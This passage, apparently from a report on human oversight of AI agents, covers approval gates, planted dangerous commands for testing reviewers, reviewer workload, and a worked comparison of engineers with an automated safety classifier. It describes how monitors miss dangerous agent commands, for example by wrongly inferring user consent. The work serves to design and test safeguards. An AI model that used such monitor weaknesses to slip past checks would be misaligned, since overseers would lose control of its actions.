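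Scoring individuals reliably takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. At that level, 70 percent of the variation between scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. They advise at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for somebody, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481 tests on average. The number rose over time because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum, having either improved or come to recognize the images. In the last six months, no screener had taken enough tests to reach 0.9.

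If the same numbers applied to engineers, giving each engineer one planted command a day would produce a rough individual score in about five months and a score reliable enough for career decisions in two years. A team of 50 would complete 500 tests in two weeks, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points.

Planted problems can also improve reviewers' performance, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In the first experiment on this, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a smartphone game about baggage screening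 found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Wolfe and colleagues also tried a remedy with airport screeners, giving them several sets of bags with few threats, then one with many. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners found threats more reliably in the set with many and remained more reliable when threats became rare again.

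Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added planted targets to a visual search task, much as airports do. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and in later experiments for either a T or an O. With planted targets, they found more of the real ones and raised no more false alarms. But when all the planted targets were one letter, the students got no better at finding the other. If the same is true of approval prompts, a company that plants only file deletions won't help engineers notice an upload of customer data. The effect could be larger or smaller for engineers, who judge one command at a time instead of searching a picture.

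A gate should tell engineers how they did on planted commands, but it need not confirm that each ordinary command was harmless. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people missed more rare targets when they learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because the constant feedback reminded them how rare the targets were.

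Seeded tests may cause distrust, because employees can feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Police agencies gave Axon poor feedback on its planted sentences. Buser and colleagues did not ask the screeners how they felt, so their data can't show whether the tests caused distrust, but the data do show that people can work with such tests for years. The screeners knew that the software was monitoring them, and they got the result of each detection immediately. This is fairer than a secret test whose results go only to a manager.

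How the scores are used probably matters more than the tests themselves. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their results, and the European Union requires extra training for those who fall below a threshold. A company would do better to start with the whole team's catch rate and share it with the team. If engineers miss most of the planted commands, the gate is probably badly designed, and cutting the number of prompts would show them that the tests can benefit them. The company should also count false alarms.

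### Give reviewers time and the power to refuse

An agent can produce requests faster than anybody can read them. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load based on how risky the decisions are. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they refuse, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load went over the limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

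All of these options take money or time, but without a limit, reviewers read less carefully. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers already choose "efficient, not perfect, oversight". A company can at least decide which work deserves reviewers' full attention.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to a tool and roll back its actions. The best evidence that people with time and information can use such power well comes from Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff often overruled wrong risk scores. Cigna's doctors also had the formal power to refuse, but the company scored them on speed.

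Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many people who missed a rare target had noticed it but answered too quickly, and could catch the mistake when they had a chance to correct their last response. An approval gate could hold each approved command for five seconds and show a cancel button. This delay comes after the person answers, unlike a forced wait before answering, which Becker and colleagues list among the remedies that failed to eliminate the effect. A cancel button won't help an engineer who never read the command.

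Reid and colleagues also propose checking whether reviewers understand what the agents did. From time to time, the company would ask reviewers to reconstruct some finished jobs from the logs, explaining what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have stepped in. It would measure how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took and which handovers between agents they missed.

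Suppose one agent reads a refund complaint, a second looks up the order and a third pays the customer. After a wrong refund, a reviewer might see that the third agent followed its instructions but miss that the second looked up the wrong order. If several reviewers make the same mistake, the log is probably too hard to follow.

This test is attractive, particularly for coding agents that run overnight, because reviewers can't pass it by ticking a box. But Reid and colleagues only recommend it and give no results from organizations that have tried it. It would also be time-consuming. If two reviewers each spent an hour on each of ten jobs a month, that would take 20 hours, and somebody would first have to establish what happened in each job.

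### A worked example: 5,000 prompts a day

A simple calculation shows how some of these choices affect the number of dangerous commands that get through. Assume that 50 engineers each see 100 approval prompts a day, spend five seconds on each, and work 20 days a month, and that one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous. The team then sees 5,000 prompts a day, of which 2.5 are dangerous, or 50 a month. Reading all 5,000 takes about seven hours of staff time.

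The catch rates come from Anthropic's planted-command test, in which people stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the automated classifier stopped 89 percent. At those rates, the engineers would stop 0.34 dangerous commands a day and the classifier would stop 2.2. The two checks overlap. People in the test caught only about 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, so the table below uses that rate instead of 13.6 percent for people when both check every prompt.

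The company could also have the classifier pass its most doubtful cases to an engineer. Suppose it passes on 1 percent of prompts, or one per engineer per day, and that each takes the engineer three minutes. Suppose also that these cases include half of the dangerous commands the classifier would otherwise have allowed, and that engineers stop half of those. Nobody has measured either of the last two shares.

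| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Dangerous commands stopped per month (of 50) | Dangerous commands missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers approve every prompt | 7 hours | 6.8 | 43.2 |
| Classifier alone | None on prompts | 44.5 | 5.5 |
| Classifier, and engineers also approve every prompt | 7 hours | 44.8 | 5.2 |
| Classifier, and engineers review the doubtful 1 percent | 2.5 hours | 45.9 | 4.1 |

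Most of the improvement comes from the classifier. If engineers also approved every command, they would spend about 140 hours a month to stop about 0.3 more dangerous commands (5 percent of 5.5), or roughly 490 hours for each extra one stopped. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would take about 36 hours for each extra dangerous command stopped.

The last row depends heavily on whether the commands the classifier is uncertain about include the dangerous ones it would otherwise allow. If the cases it referred to the engineers included only a tenth of those dangerous commands, the engineers would stop about one more every four months. There is some reason for optimism, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A company could have the classifier refer a command to the engineer whenever it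 detects danger but infers that she agreed, since she would know what she had agreed to.

The catch rates could also be wrong for this team. But even if its engineers stopped half of the dangerous commands on their own projects, they would catch 25 a month, far fewer than the classifier. Five seconds per prompt is probably too low, since an engineer also needs time to get back to what she was doing. At 30 seconds per prompt, approving everything would take about 42 hours a day, the work of at least five people. If the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless commands, as in Anthropic's earlier sample, it would stop about 20 a day, and the agents would have to find another way to do the work.

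Even among the doubtful cases, only about one in 360 would be dangerous. An engineer who reviewed one doubtful case a day would see a dangerous command roughly once every year and a half, so the rare-target effect could make her careless again. The company could plant one dangerous command per engineer every two weeks. About 9 percent of the cases engineers reviewed would then be dangerous, whether real or planted, and within a month the company would have 100 results to check the assumption that engineers stop half of the dangerous commands they review.

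About four dangerous commands a month would still get through, so the company would also need backups and tight limits on what the agents can reach.
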